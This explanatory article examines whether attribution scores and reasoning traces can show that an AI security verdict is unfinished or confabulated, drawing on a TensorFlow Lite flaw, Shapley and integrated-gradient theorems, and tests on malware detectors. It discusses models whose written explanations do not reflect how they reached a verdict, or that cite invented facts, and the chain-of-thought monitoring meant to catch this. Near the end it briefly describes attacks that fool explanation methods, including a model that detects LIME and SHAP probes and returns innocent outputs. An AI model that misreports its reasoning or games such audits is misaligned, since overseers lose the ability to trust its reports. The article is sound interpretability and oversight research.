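# Can attribution scores and reasoning traces show that an AI model's security verdict is unfinished or confabulated?

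## Security verdicts and the explanations that come with them

A security verdict is a conclusion about security, such as "this function contains a flaw an attacker can use" or "this network alert is harmless." Human experts and rule-based tools used to reach nearly all such verdicts. AI models now produce many of them, along with reasons in the form of highlighted parts of the input or written analysis. People rely partly on those reasons to decide whether to trust the verdict. But a model may have answered before it had what it needed to answer, and the reasons it gave may have had little to do with how it reached the verdict.

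Verdicts on source code go mostly to developers, who must decide whether to work on a fix. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading security and software-engineering venues, and found that 88% of them define the task narrowly, as a yes-or-no decision about one function at a time.

Another program can act on a malware verdict. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype agent that takes a suspicious file apart with decompilers (tools that turn machine code into readable code), summarises the functions it finds and classifies the file as malicious or benign. Microsoft judged one of the agent's reports strong enough to justify automatic blocking, and Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, now blocks that sample. In a harder trial, on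 nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's other automated tools could classify, 89% of the files the agent flagged were malicious. It caught about a quarter of the malware and flagged 4% of the harmless files. If it labelled every file either malicious or benign, those figures imply that roughly half of the files it labelled benign were malicious.

The verdict "harmless" also carries most of the risk in alert triage. Microsoft documents a Security Alert Triage Agent that reads alerts about phishing mail, user accounts and cloud servers (the last two still in preview). The agent leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies an alert as malicious, but closes the alert itself if it classifies it as a false positive. It attaches a written explanation to both verdicts, but the normal workflow leads a person to read it only when the verdict is malicious.

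An attribution score is a number given to each part of the input for its share in the model's output. The simplest way to get one is to remove a part and run the model again. If a classifier gives a function a 0.90 probability of being vulnerable, and 0.60 once an analyst blanks out one variable, that variable scores 0.30. The effect of a removal often depends on what else is there, so more elaborate methods repeat it with many combinations of the other parts present and average the differences. Gradient methods instead calculate how fast the output changes when each input value shifts slightly, using the same calculus that trains the network. With any of these methods, an analyst applies it to the model from outside and gets a kind of heat map, which marks places in the code without any explanation of why they mattered.

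A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes before its answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so early steps become input for later steps and for the verdict. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, adds that a model restarted from an edited trace cannot distinguish the edits from its own words. The trace can therefore shape the verdict, but it doesn't have to, because the model also processes the original input at every step and may reach its answer through computation that the trace doesn't show. An explanation that the model writes after its verdict cannot have contributed to that verdict.

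### A division by zero

A small function in TensorFlow Lite, a version of the machine-learning platform TensorFlow for phones and other small devices, illustrates the difficulties. TensorFlow Lite's Split operator cuts an array of numbers into equal pieces, and the function `ResizeOutputTensors` calculates the size of each piece, given the number of pieces as the argument `num_splits`. It first checks that `input_size % num_splits == 0`, meaning that the division leaves no remainder, and stops with an error otherwise. Then it divides `input_size` by `num_splits` and gives every output array the resulting size along the chosen axis.

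If `num_splits` is zero, the program crashes. The check on the line before doesn't prevent this, because taking a remainder involves the same division. You can't tell from the function alone whether `num_splits` can be zero. Every caller might validate it first, in which case no attacker could trigger the crash. Risse and colleagues open their paper with this function for that reason, and they report that most of the functions they examined depend on outside context in the same way.

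An attacker can make `num_splits` 0 in this code by crafting a neural network for TensorFlow Lite to run, according to NVD's *CVE-2021-29599 Detail* (2021), the entry for this flaw in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. GitHub's *GHSA-97WF-P777-86JQ* (2021), the advisory for the same flaw, locates it in both the remainder check and the division. The flaw is minor, and MITRE's *Division by zero in TFLite's implementation of `Split`* (2021) rates its severity at 2.5 out of 10. TensorFlow's developers fixed it in version 2.5.0 and in four older release lines.

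So "vulnerable" is the right answer. But a model that gives this answer after reading only the function, without checking its callers, has made an unfinished judgement, meaning a verdict given before the model had the evidence or had done the analysis needed to establish it. If every caller had rejected zero, the same model with the same input would have given the same answer and been wrong. A correct verdict on a single case therefore doesn't show that the judgement was finished.

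Attribution scores distribute credit over the input, so callers that were left out of the input receive no score. A high score on the division line is equally consistent with a careful verdict and a hasty one. Anyone who knows that the input held a single function can already tell that something was missing, without computing a score. The scores are more interesting when the callers were available and the model appears to have ignored them.

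A confabulated judgement is a verdict presented with reasons that did not produce it, or that cite facts which do not exist. If the model has still seen only the one function and writes that a caller passes zero, it has no basis for the claim, even though the database entry shows that a zero can get through. If it also names a caller that does not exist, it has invented a fact. Or suppose the model recognised `ResizeOutputTensors` from its training data, where the public advisory has been available since 2021, and then wrote an analysis of the division as though it had worked out the flaw. Even if every sentence of that analysis is correct, it is a confabulation if the recognition produced the verdict and the analysis played no part.

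The word "confabulation" comes from neurology, where it described the false memories that some patients with brain damage report in good faith. Researchers studying split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, extended it to the false reasons people give for their own actions. In the best-known case, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left, which controls speech. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Healthy people do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. The shoppers explained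 their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position.

Amii contrasts models sharply with people, saying that when people think out loud, we can usually safely assume their words match their thoughts. Psychological research weakens that contrast, although the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were explaining a choice after making it, which is harder than describing it as it happens. Calling a model's explanation confabulated does not imply that the model intends to deceive.

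### True of the code, true of the computation

The definition of confabulation covers two different faults: a reason can be ungrounded, and an explanation can be unfaithful. A reason is grounded if the code or data supports it, whether or not it drove the verdict. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, whether or not that computation was sound. A reviewer can check grounding by reading the code, but checking faithfulness requires evidence about the model.

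Companies promise both groundedness and faithfulness. On the *Project Ire* home page, Microsoft promises groundedness by saying that its malware reports tie each claim to a function, behaviour or artifact that the agent observed. In announcing the expansion of its triage agent, Microsoft (2026) offers reasoning that explains how the agent reached each decision, a promise of faithfulness, which is much harder to check.

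All four combinations can occur. In the cases below, each a hypothetical one about `ResizeOutputTensors`, the model has the rest of the program available.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The model follows `num_splits` back to the neural-network file, finds nothing that rules out zero, and answers "vulnerable" on that ground. | The model gives the same correct explanation, but it answered "vulnerable" because it recognised the function's name. |
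| **Ungrounded** | The model mistakes the even-split check for a guard against zero, and answers "safe" for that reason. | The model cites a caller that does not exist, and it answered "vulnerable" because the code resembles other flawed code. |

The model that misreads the even-split check gives a faithful report of bad reasoning. Its explanation is useful because it shows the exact step where the analysis went wrong, though someone who compares it with the code and finds the error may wrongly conclude that the model made up its reasons. The model that recognised the function's name gives an explanation that would pass any audit against the code but doesn't reflect how it reached its verdict. This would show only if somebody changed the code, say by adding a check for zero, and saw that the verdict stayed the same.

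A model may invent a caller early in its trace and then base its whole analysis on that caller. The verdict is confabulated because the caller does not exist, but the trace is faithful to the extent that it shows the invention that drove the verdict. "Confabulated" can therefore mean that a verdict rests on invented facts or that a trace misreports what produced the verdict, and evidence of one failure does not settle whether the other occurred.

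A judgement can be unfinished even if the explanation for it is grounded and faithful. A model that writes "this function divides by an argument without excluding zero, so it is vulnerable" gives a grounded reason, and quite possibly the real one, but the reason is insufficient because it doesn't address whether callers can pass zero. A faithful trace can make such a gap visible. Even then, a step missing from the text is weak evidence that the model skipped it, since a model can use information without mentioning it.

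Explanations can also be plausible, meaning that readers find them convincing, whether or not they are faithful or true. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give an example from C, where a zero character marks the end of a string of text. A program measured a string with `strlen`, allocated a buffer for two copies, and filled it with `strcpy` and `strcat`. The model's explanation was that zero characters inside the string would make `strlen` return too small a size, so the copies would overflow the buffer. This is wrong because all three functions stop at the same zero character. For a string of length *n*, the program had allocated 2*n* + 1 bytes, enough for both copies and the final terminator, provided that the size calculation itself does not overflow. Three AI judges accepted the analysis and two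 human reviewers rejected it. As Li and colleagues note, the case shows that the judges made an error, but it does not show whether the model used the mistaken argument to reach its verdict.

Project Ire provides a milder example. Its agent correctly classified a program that shuts down antivirus software, but misread one function as a defence against debugging. A validator tool, which compares the agent's claims with its evidence log and with statements from human experts, flagged that claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later traced the problem to the decompiler's rules. The validator could not establish how much the misreading had influenced the verdict.

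### Four properties and four levels of access

Li and colleagues distinguish four properties that people tend to treat as one when they call a model's reasoning "transparent".

Reasoning visibility means only that an observer has access to some record of the model's reasoning. That record may be inaccurate, incomplete or useless.

Mechanistic faithfulness relates the trace to the model's computation. A step in a trace is faithful only if the model's activations (the numbers that pass between the layers of the network) encode the step's content and that encoding causally contributes to the output. If the model writes "no caller checks for zero", that idea must affect the verdict; finding it somewhere inside the network is not enough. This definition can miss confabulation because it applies to each step separately, so every step could pass the test while the trace omits the factor that counted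 most. Li and colleagues list incompleteness among the typical failures of faithfulness, but testing the steps that are present will not reveal it.

A behaviour is mechanistically localizable when researchers can isolate a compact part of the network, such as one direction in its activations, and change the behaviour predictably by intervening there. This requires more than an internal representation. A verdict on `ResizeOutputTensors` might depend on a real computation about callers that is spread too widely across the network for any such part to exist. Failure to find one therefore does not prove that the trace is unfaithful.

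A property is behaviourally monitorable, for a given class of monitors, if such a monitor can detect it from the trace or the response more accurately than a baseline does on held-out test cases. The monitor may be a person or another model. To show that unfinished judgements are monitorable, for instance, one would need verdicts that someone had independently labelled as finished or unfinished, and a monitor that picks out the unfinished ones more accurately than a rule that always guesses the more common label. The result would hold only for that monitor, since a security engineer may spot the missing callers when a small language model does not.

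Li and colleagues argue that evidence for faithfulness does not by itself establish monitorability, and that evidence for monitorability does not by itself establish faithfulness. In their experiments, one monitor fails on security analyses even though the model's internals provide some causal evidence relevant to faithfulness. The argument seems right from the definitions alone, because a faithful trace can be too technical for its reader, and a monitor can judge a verdict correctly from the final answer without using the trace.

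How much an observer can establish also depends on what they can see, which the same paper sorts into four tiers by distance from the model's computation. Tier I is the internal computation itself, including activations and the causal pathways through them. Tier II is the raw reasoning trace. Tier III is a processed trace, such as a summary that the provider releases in place of the original. Tier IV is the explanation that a user sees in an interface or report. The paper has no separate tier for attribution scores. Gradient methods need Tier I access, while removal methods only require rerunning the model on altered input.

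Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A summary may drop hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For `ResizeOutputTensors`, the raw trace might include a remark that the callers are not shown and that the model would have to assume zero is possible. If the summary omits that remark, the developer reads a confident sentence about a division by zero and, without the raw trace, cannot see that the judgement is unfinished.

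Analysts who use commercial products mostly work at Tier IV. They see the triage agent's verdict, for example, on a card that highlights key evidence, with another pane showing the steps the agent took. Doubts can still appear at this tier. One Project Ire report states that the agent could not determine without additional context whether certain functions, which send requests to device drivers, were malicious. Project Ire also keeps an auditable log of its tools' results, which Microsoft calls a chain of evidence. This log falls outside the four tiers because it records actions and their results rather than reasoning, but it may be more useful for identifying an unfinished judgement. If the log is complete and contains no sign that the agent opened a function's callers, a reviewer can conclude that it never did, without having to decide whether the model's account of its reasoning is faithful.

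## What can be proved about attribution scores

Many security classifiers take in a function or a file and output a probability, without keeping a log that a reviewer could search for missing steps. An analyst can still compute attribution scores for such a verdict. The most widely used attribution methods have exact mathematical definitions, so researchers can prove some things about what the scores can reveal before testing them on a real classifier.

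### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley introduced the values that bear his name in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP method on them. The inputs take the place of the players, and the model's output is the thing to divide. Write $F$ for the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ for the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. The score of input $i$ is then

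$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when $i$ is added to the inputs in $S$. The formula has an easier reading, also given in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). If the inputs are added one at a time, the formula gives the average change in output when $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

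Suppose a detector looks for two things in a function: D, a division by a parameter, and N, the lack of any visible check that the parameter isn't zero. An output above 0.6 means "vulnerable". Detector A outputs 0.1 if it finds neither, 0.5 for D alone, 0.2 for N alone and 0.9 for both. (D alone is a division with a visible zero check, which this detector lets pass.)

Suppose a function has both D and N, like the TensorFlow Lite function that divides by `num_splits`. Adding D first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5, a change of 0.4. Adding D second raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, a change of 0.7. D's score is the average of these changes, 0.55. N changes the output by 0.1 when added first and by 0.4 when added second, so its score is 0.25.

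The two scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the output for this function (0.9) and the output with neither input present (0.1). Scores have the property called completeness when they sum to the output minus the output at a baseline. Shapley values always have it, because the separate changes add up to the whole difference whatever order the inputs are added in.

### Integrated gradients

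Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to repair a flaw in plain gradients. Take a model whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 without it. Integrated gradients avoid this by following the slope all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

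$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. The integral is the average slope for input $i$ along that line, and multiplying it by the change in $i$ gives the change in output attributed to $i$. Completeness holds here too, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores add up to something close to the right total.

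The method needs values between "absent" and "present", which detector A doesn't have. The simplest way to fill them in is $f = 0.1 + 0.4d + 0.1n + 0.3dn$, where $d$ and $n$ run from 0 to 1. The slope for $d$ is $0.4 + 0.3n$, and $n$ averages 0.5 along the line, so D scores 0.55 again. N again scores 0.25.

On other models the two methods can disagree. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

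### The choice of baseline

Before using either formula, an analyst has to choose a baseline to stand in for absent inputs, because most networks can't run with part of the input missing. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for pictures. For text, they set each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) to zero, which works mathematically but doesn't correspond to any real text. In the detector example, the baseline is a function that doesn't divide by a parameter and contains a visible zero check.

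Suppose the analyst instead picks the patched version of the function as the baseline, which keeps the division and only adds a zero check. D is the same in both versions, so it scores 0, and N gets the whole difference, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Both sets of scores are correct, but the original baseline was code with nothing suspicious in it. Comparing the function with its patched version is probably closer to what a developer wants to know. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar suggestion for loan decisions, where a baseline can keep the features an applicant can't change at their actual values.

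Another option is to average over many possible values of the absent inputs. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, averages over the values that tend to occur with the inputs that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give nonzero scores to inputs the model never uses. Their linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten inputs, yet those inputs received nonzero scores when the average was taken over the training data. With a fixed baseline, all seven scored zero. A malware classifier that ignores file names could appear to rely on them if certain names are common among malicious files.

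Lundberg and Lee argued that only one method of this additive kind has three desirable properties, and people often cite this as a reason to trust SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi found a mistake in the argument, since a method that always adds the inputs in one fixed order has the same three properties but gives different scores. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a corrected version with an added symmetry condition. But even the corrected theorem only determines how to divide the credit after someone has chosen what it means for an input to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

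### Two detectors with the same scores

Detector B looks for the same two things as detector A and uses the same threshold of 0.6.

| | Neither | D alone | N alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Detector B | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

In detector B, D always adds 0.55 and N always adds 0.25, whichever is added first, so these are its Shapley values, the same as detector A's. Integrated gradients, with the gaps filled in as before, give the same two numbers. Both detectors output 0.9 for the function and call it vulnerable. But only detector B flags a division that has a zero check, because its output for that case, 0.65, is above the threshold.

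This difference matters for telling whether a judgement is unfinished. Detector A calls a division vulnerable only if it finds that the check is missing, whereas detector B calls any division by a parameter vulnerable, so it has in effect skipped looking for the check. The score of 0.25 for N suggests that detector B took the missing check into account, and in a sense it did, since its output rose from 0.65 to 0.9. But the scores divide up the probability, while the verdict depends only on which side of the 0.6 threshold the probability falls, and both outputs are above it.

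The detectors get the same scores because averaging hides an interaction between D and N. In detector A, D adds 0.4 on its own and N adds 0.1, and the two together add a further 0.3. Shapley values split that 0.3 equally, which brings D to 0.55 and N to 0.25. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) describes this merging as a defect of standard SHAP and proposes a method for reporting interactions separately. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address interactions or the logic the network uses.

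Any detector that outputs 0.1 for neither D nor N, 0.9 for both, and 0.3 more for D alone than for N alone has these scores. For example, a detector that outputs 0.95 for D alone and 0.65 for N alone could have them, and it would raise an alarm for either one alone.

Callers left out of the input still get no score, a rule that Lundberg and Lee formally require and call missingness. Completeness can make the gap harder to notice, because the scores for D and N add up to the full 0.8, with no remainder that might hint at missing evidence. An analyst could add "no caller shown" as a third input, much as N already represents a missing check. But the analyst would first have to realise that callers matter, and then run the detector with a caller included to score the new input.

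### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Two invented detectors can't rule out that the scores are a good guide to most real models, or that a cleverer way of reading them would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result, which applies to every method that is both complete and linear. The method must be linear, but the model need not be. If a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, a linear method gives each input the score its own function would get alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients both meet this requirement.

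The theorem concerns local behaviour, meaning how the output changes when one input moves within some range of its present value and the others stay put. An analyst might want to know whether the output goes up or down when the input increases, or whether it changes at all. A test is any rule that looks at the scores and chooses between two such possibilities. Its sensitivity and specificity are its chances of being right under each possibility, measured on whichever model it handles worst. Under two conditions, the theorem states that

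$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

No test based on attribution scores can guarantee that its probabilities of being right under each of the two possibilities add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1, because it is right half the time under each possibility. Always giving the same answer also achieves 1, because it is right every time under one possibility and never under the other.

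One condition is that the input can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the analyst is asking about. The other is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

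A malware detector with a single input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the input is the share of a file that is encrypted. The detector outputs 0.7 for a file with a share of 0.5, and 0.2 for the baseline file, which has no encryption. By completeness, the input's attribution score must be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Consider two versions of this detector. As the share goes from 0.4 to 0.6, one version's output rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the other's falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Both output 0.7 at a share of 0.5, and in either version a straight line can connect the output at 0.4 to the baseline output at zero. Both versions therefore get the same score. A test that uses only the score must answer "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both, so it is right about the rising version with probability $p$ and about the falling version with probability $1-p$.

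Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction works for any local behaviour and any score. They keep the function unchanged inside the neighbourhood and change it elsewhere so that the output at the baseline produces the score they want. The other inputs have no effect in these models, so their scores are zero and provide no clue.

Detectors A and B only illustrate the theorem. Their inputs are either present or absent, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to inputs with discrete values only if there are more than a few possible values. The problem also has a different cause. The scores of A and B do not show how two inputs work together, while the malware example has only one input, and its score reflects what the detector does far from the file being examined.

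The guarantee fails in the worst case, but the scores could still work well on the models that training tends to produce. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by looking at averages. For simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with a suitable baseline and $a$ drawn from a bell curve, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope more than a quarter but less than half of the time. They also found that SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all their experiments with trained networks, none of which were security classifiers.

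### Rankings of correlated inputs

A newer result, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), concerns what happens when someone trains the same kind of model several times and ranks its inputs by overall importance, for example by average SHAP score. Suppose a malware classifier receives both the number of functions a program imports and the size of its import table, which nearly always increase together. One trained model may rely on the number and another on the size, and both may predict equally well.

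The theorem assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, some model gives the first a higher score and some other model gives the second a higher score. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. They then ask for a ranking that is stable, faithful and complete. A stable ranking is the same for every model. The other two terms have unusual meanings here. A faithful ranking agrees with the order of a model's scores, whether or not those scores reflect the model's computation. A complete ranking places one input above the other in every pair; the term does not refer to scores adding up.

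No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. If it is complete, it must rank one of the two inputs higher, say the number of imports. If it is also stable, it ranks that input higher for every model. But the size has a higher score for some model, and the ranking isn't faithful for that model.

The proof is short enough to check by hand, so the main uncertainty is when its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold if the inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure is random and favours neither, although they describe one step of that argument as informal. Real inputs are seldom perfectly interchangeable. If the number of imports is consistently the better predictor, it could rank higher in every training run, and the theorem would not apply.

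The paper is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. Its title page names no journal or conference, so it is best treated as unreviewed. The researchers checked the core proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This protects against errors of logic but doesn't show whether real classifiers satisfy the assumption. They also wrongly write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although Shapley values have both. Sarpong and Commey make a similar error.

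The ranking theorem is of little help in interpreting a single verdict from a single classifier. It is more useful to an analyst when a supplier retrains a classifier and a different input moves to the top of the list. That change alone doesn't show that either ranking was wrong about its model. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more models and treating inputs as tied when the average can't separate them. The resulting ranking is more stable, but it describes what models of this kind tend to use and can't explain why the deployed model gave its verdict.

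### Ways around the limits

Attribution scores are much more informative if the analyst already knows something about the model. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that the score of input $i$ is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, its weight times its difference from its average, so anyone who knows the average can recover the weight (unless the input equals its average). Similarly, an analyst who knows that each input to the detector adds a fixed amount can reconstruct all of detector B from the scores of 0.55 and 0.25 and the output of 0.9, and can therefore rule out detector A.

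*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. It compares the set of models that would have given the observed output with the subset that would also have given the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset is less complex, which roughly means that its models are less able to fit random labels. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but informative if the slopes and curvature are known to be small.

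Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in an input. This is consistent with the finding about gradients, despite the apparent conflict, because the two results use different standards. A gradient accurately describes how the model behaves very close to one input, but the model can still behave in almost any way elsewhere.

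This option requires someone to establish that the model is simple. Developers could do this for a shallow decision tree that sorts alerts, but it is hard to imagine for a language model that reads code. A good vulnerability detector shouldn't be additive anyway, since a missing zero check matters only if the code contains a division that needs it. Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input, but that is also a lot to guarantee.

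Testing a specific change to the code is often easier than using attribution scores. An analyst can determine whether the verdict on a division depends on the missing zero check by adding the check and running the detector again. Detector A then outputs 0.5, and detector B outputs 0.65. Computing the Shapley values already requires this run, but averaging its result with those of other runs hides it.

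Bilodeau and colleagues prove that direct questioning also works for inputs that vary continuously. To find out whether an input affects the output, the analyst tries $n$ random values near the present one and looks for a large enough change. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that counts, $\delta$ is how far the input may move, and $L$ is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a better than 90% chance of finding an effect. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten. The analyst also needs a value for $L$, because without a limit on steepness a narrow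 spike could sit between any two of the values tried.

Finally, an analyst can use attribution scores to decide what to test. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave, and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to examine the network's design, and the design, rather than the scores, was their evidence that the network didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. Similarly, a high score on a function's name would be a good reason to rename the function and see whether the verdict changes.

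The impossibility theorems don't undermine this use, since no conclusion rests on the scores alone. But the suggestions aren't guaranteed to be good, and a low score is a poor reason to leave something untested. For example, a third detector might output 0.5 for neither D nor N, 0.5 for D alone, 0.1 for N alone and 0.9 for both. N lowers the output by 0.4 when added before D and raises it by 0.4 when added after D, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet adding a zero check to the function would remove N, which would lower the output from 0.9 to 0.5 and change the verdict to "safe".

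## Tests of attribution scores on security classifiers

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst case, so attribution scores still have to be tested on security classifiers. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues made one of the first broad attempts in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). They rebuilt four published neural-network detectors. Drebin+ detects Android malware from an app's permissions, hardware requests and network addresses, while DAMD uses the app's instructions. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 document properties, and VulDeePecker detects vulnerabilities in short snippets of C and C++. Accuracy ranged from 91% for VulDeePecker to 99% for Mimicus+.

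The researchers applied six attribution methods to these detectors. Three need access to the network's internals: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. The other three only query the network. LIME makes copies of the input with random features removed, runs the network on them, and fits a linear formula to the results. SHAP does the same, weighting the copies so that the formula estimates Shapley values. LEMNA, designed for security, fits a mixture of linear formulas.

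### Removing the top-scored features

Nobody knows the right scores for a neural network in advance, so Warnecke and colleagues tested them indirectly. They removed the $k$ features with the highest scores and recorded how strongly the network still favoured its original verdict $c$:

$$DA_k(x) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c$$

The test replaced features with zeros for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, instructions with ones that do nothing for DAMD, and token embeddings with zeros for VulDeePecker. If a method has found what the network relies on, the measured value should fall quickly as $k$ grows. The area under the resulting curve summarises the test, and a smaller area is better.

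The table gives averages over the four detectors. Sparsity is higher when more scores are close to zero, which leaves an analyst fewer features to read. The last column gives the share of top features that stayed the same when the researchers reran a method on the same input.

| Method | Area after removal (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
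| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 |

On DAMD, integrated gradients and LRP were the only methods whose top features had much effect on the verdict, with areas of about 0.50 against 0.86 or more for the rest. Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, but they tested the model's behavior close to the current input. The DAMD test sets features to zero, which is nearly what integrated gradients measure if the baseline is also zero, so it probably slightly overstates the method's performance. A file with its top 25 features set to zero may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output may fall for that reason alone.

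Even a perfect result would show only that a feature matters to the model, not that it matters to security. A snippet from the VulDeePecker data illustrates the difference. The code copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. Integrated gradients highlighted the call to `wmemset`, which fills the source buffer. LIME highlighted `memmove`, which does the overflowing copy, and scored `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. A security engineer would prefer LIME's answer, but the network may well have reacted to `wmemset`. The averages don't show which method better reflects the network's behavior here, because the two had almost identical areas on VulDeePecker, 0.571 for LIME and 0.574 for integrated gradients. Finding out would require removing each call from this snippet and running the network again.

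Warnecke and colleagues also tested whether each method gives a usable explanation for every input, which they call completeness. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA reveal little unless some of the altered copies of an input get the opposite verdict. If at least 5% of the copies must do so, these methods fail on 66% of the apps in the Drebin+ data and 45% of those in the DAMD data. Most of the failures involve harmless apps. In the Drebin+ data, 97% of the malicious apps meet the requirement but only 24% of the harmless ones do, because removing a suspicious feature easily makes malware look harmless, while removing features from a harmless app seldom makes it look malicious. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. These methods are therefore most likely to give an empty explanation when an analyst wants to know why a detector let an app through.

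The methods that use random copies were also unstable. On DAMD, two runs of SHAP on the same app shared on average fewer than one of their top 50 features. The exact Shapley values don't change between runs, so the differences come from how SHAP estimates them, and using more copies would probably reduce them. But that would take longer, and LEMNA already needed more than 11 minutes per app on DAMD, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LRP.

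Warnecke and colleagues rated all six methods as weak on robustness, the last criterion, based on attacks that others had published. One attack changes the verdict while keeping the explanation nearly the same, and another keeps the verdict but produces whatever explanation the attacker wants. A third, against LIME and SHAP, uses a model that detects the artificial copies and gives innocent-looking outputs for them, which would let a dishonest supplier hide what a classifier relies on. Most of these attacks were developed for other kinds of data, and small, invisible changes are harder to make to a program than to a photograph.

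### Artefacts in the training data

The scores were most useful for revealing artefacts, which are patterns in the training data that separate the classes but have nothing to do with security. Mimicus+ relied heavily on how much JavaScript a PDF contained. That is reasonable, since 88% of the malicious files had some and only 6% of the harmless ones did, although an attacker could avoid using JavaScript. But it also used an artefact, the number of boxes in US letter size. Drebin+ classified several apps as harmless because they used the touchscreen, appeared in the launcher menu and had permission to use the internet, which is also true of plenty of malware.

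The scores also identified real signs of malware. Permission to send text messages scored highly in Drebin+, and some Android malware makes money by secretly texting premium numbers. In the GoldDream malware family, the instructions DAMD relied on belonged to the function that intercepts the victim's messages and calls.

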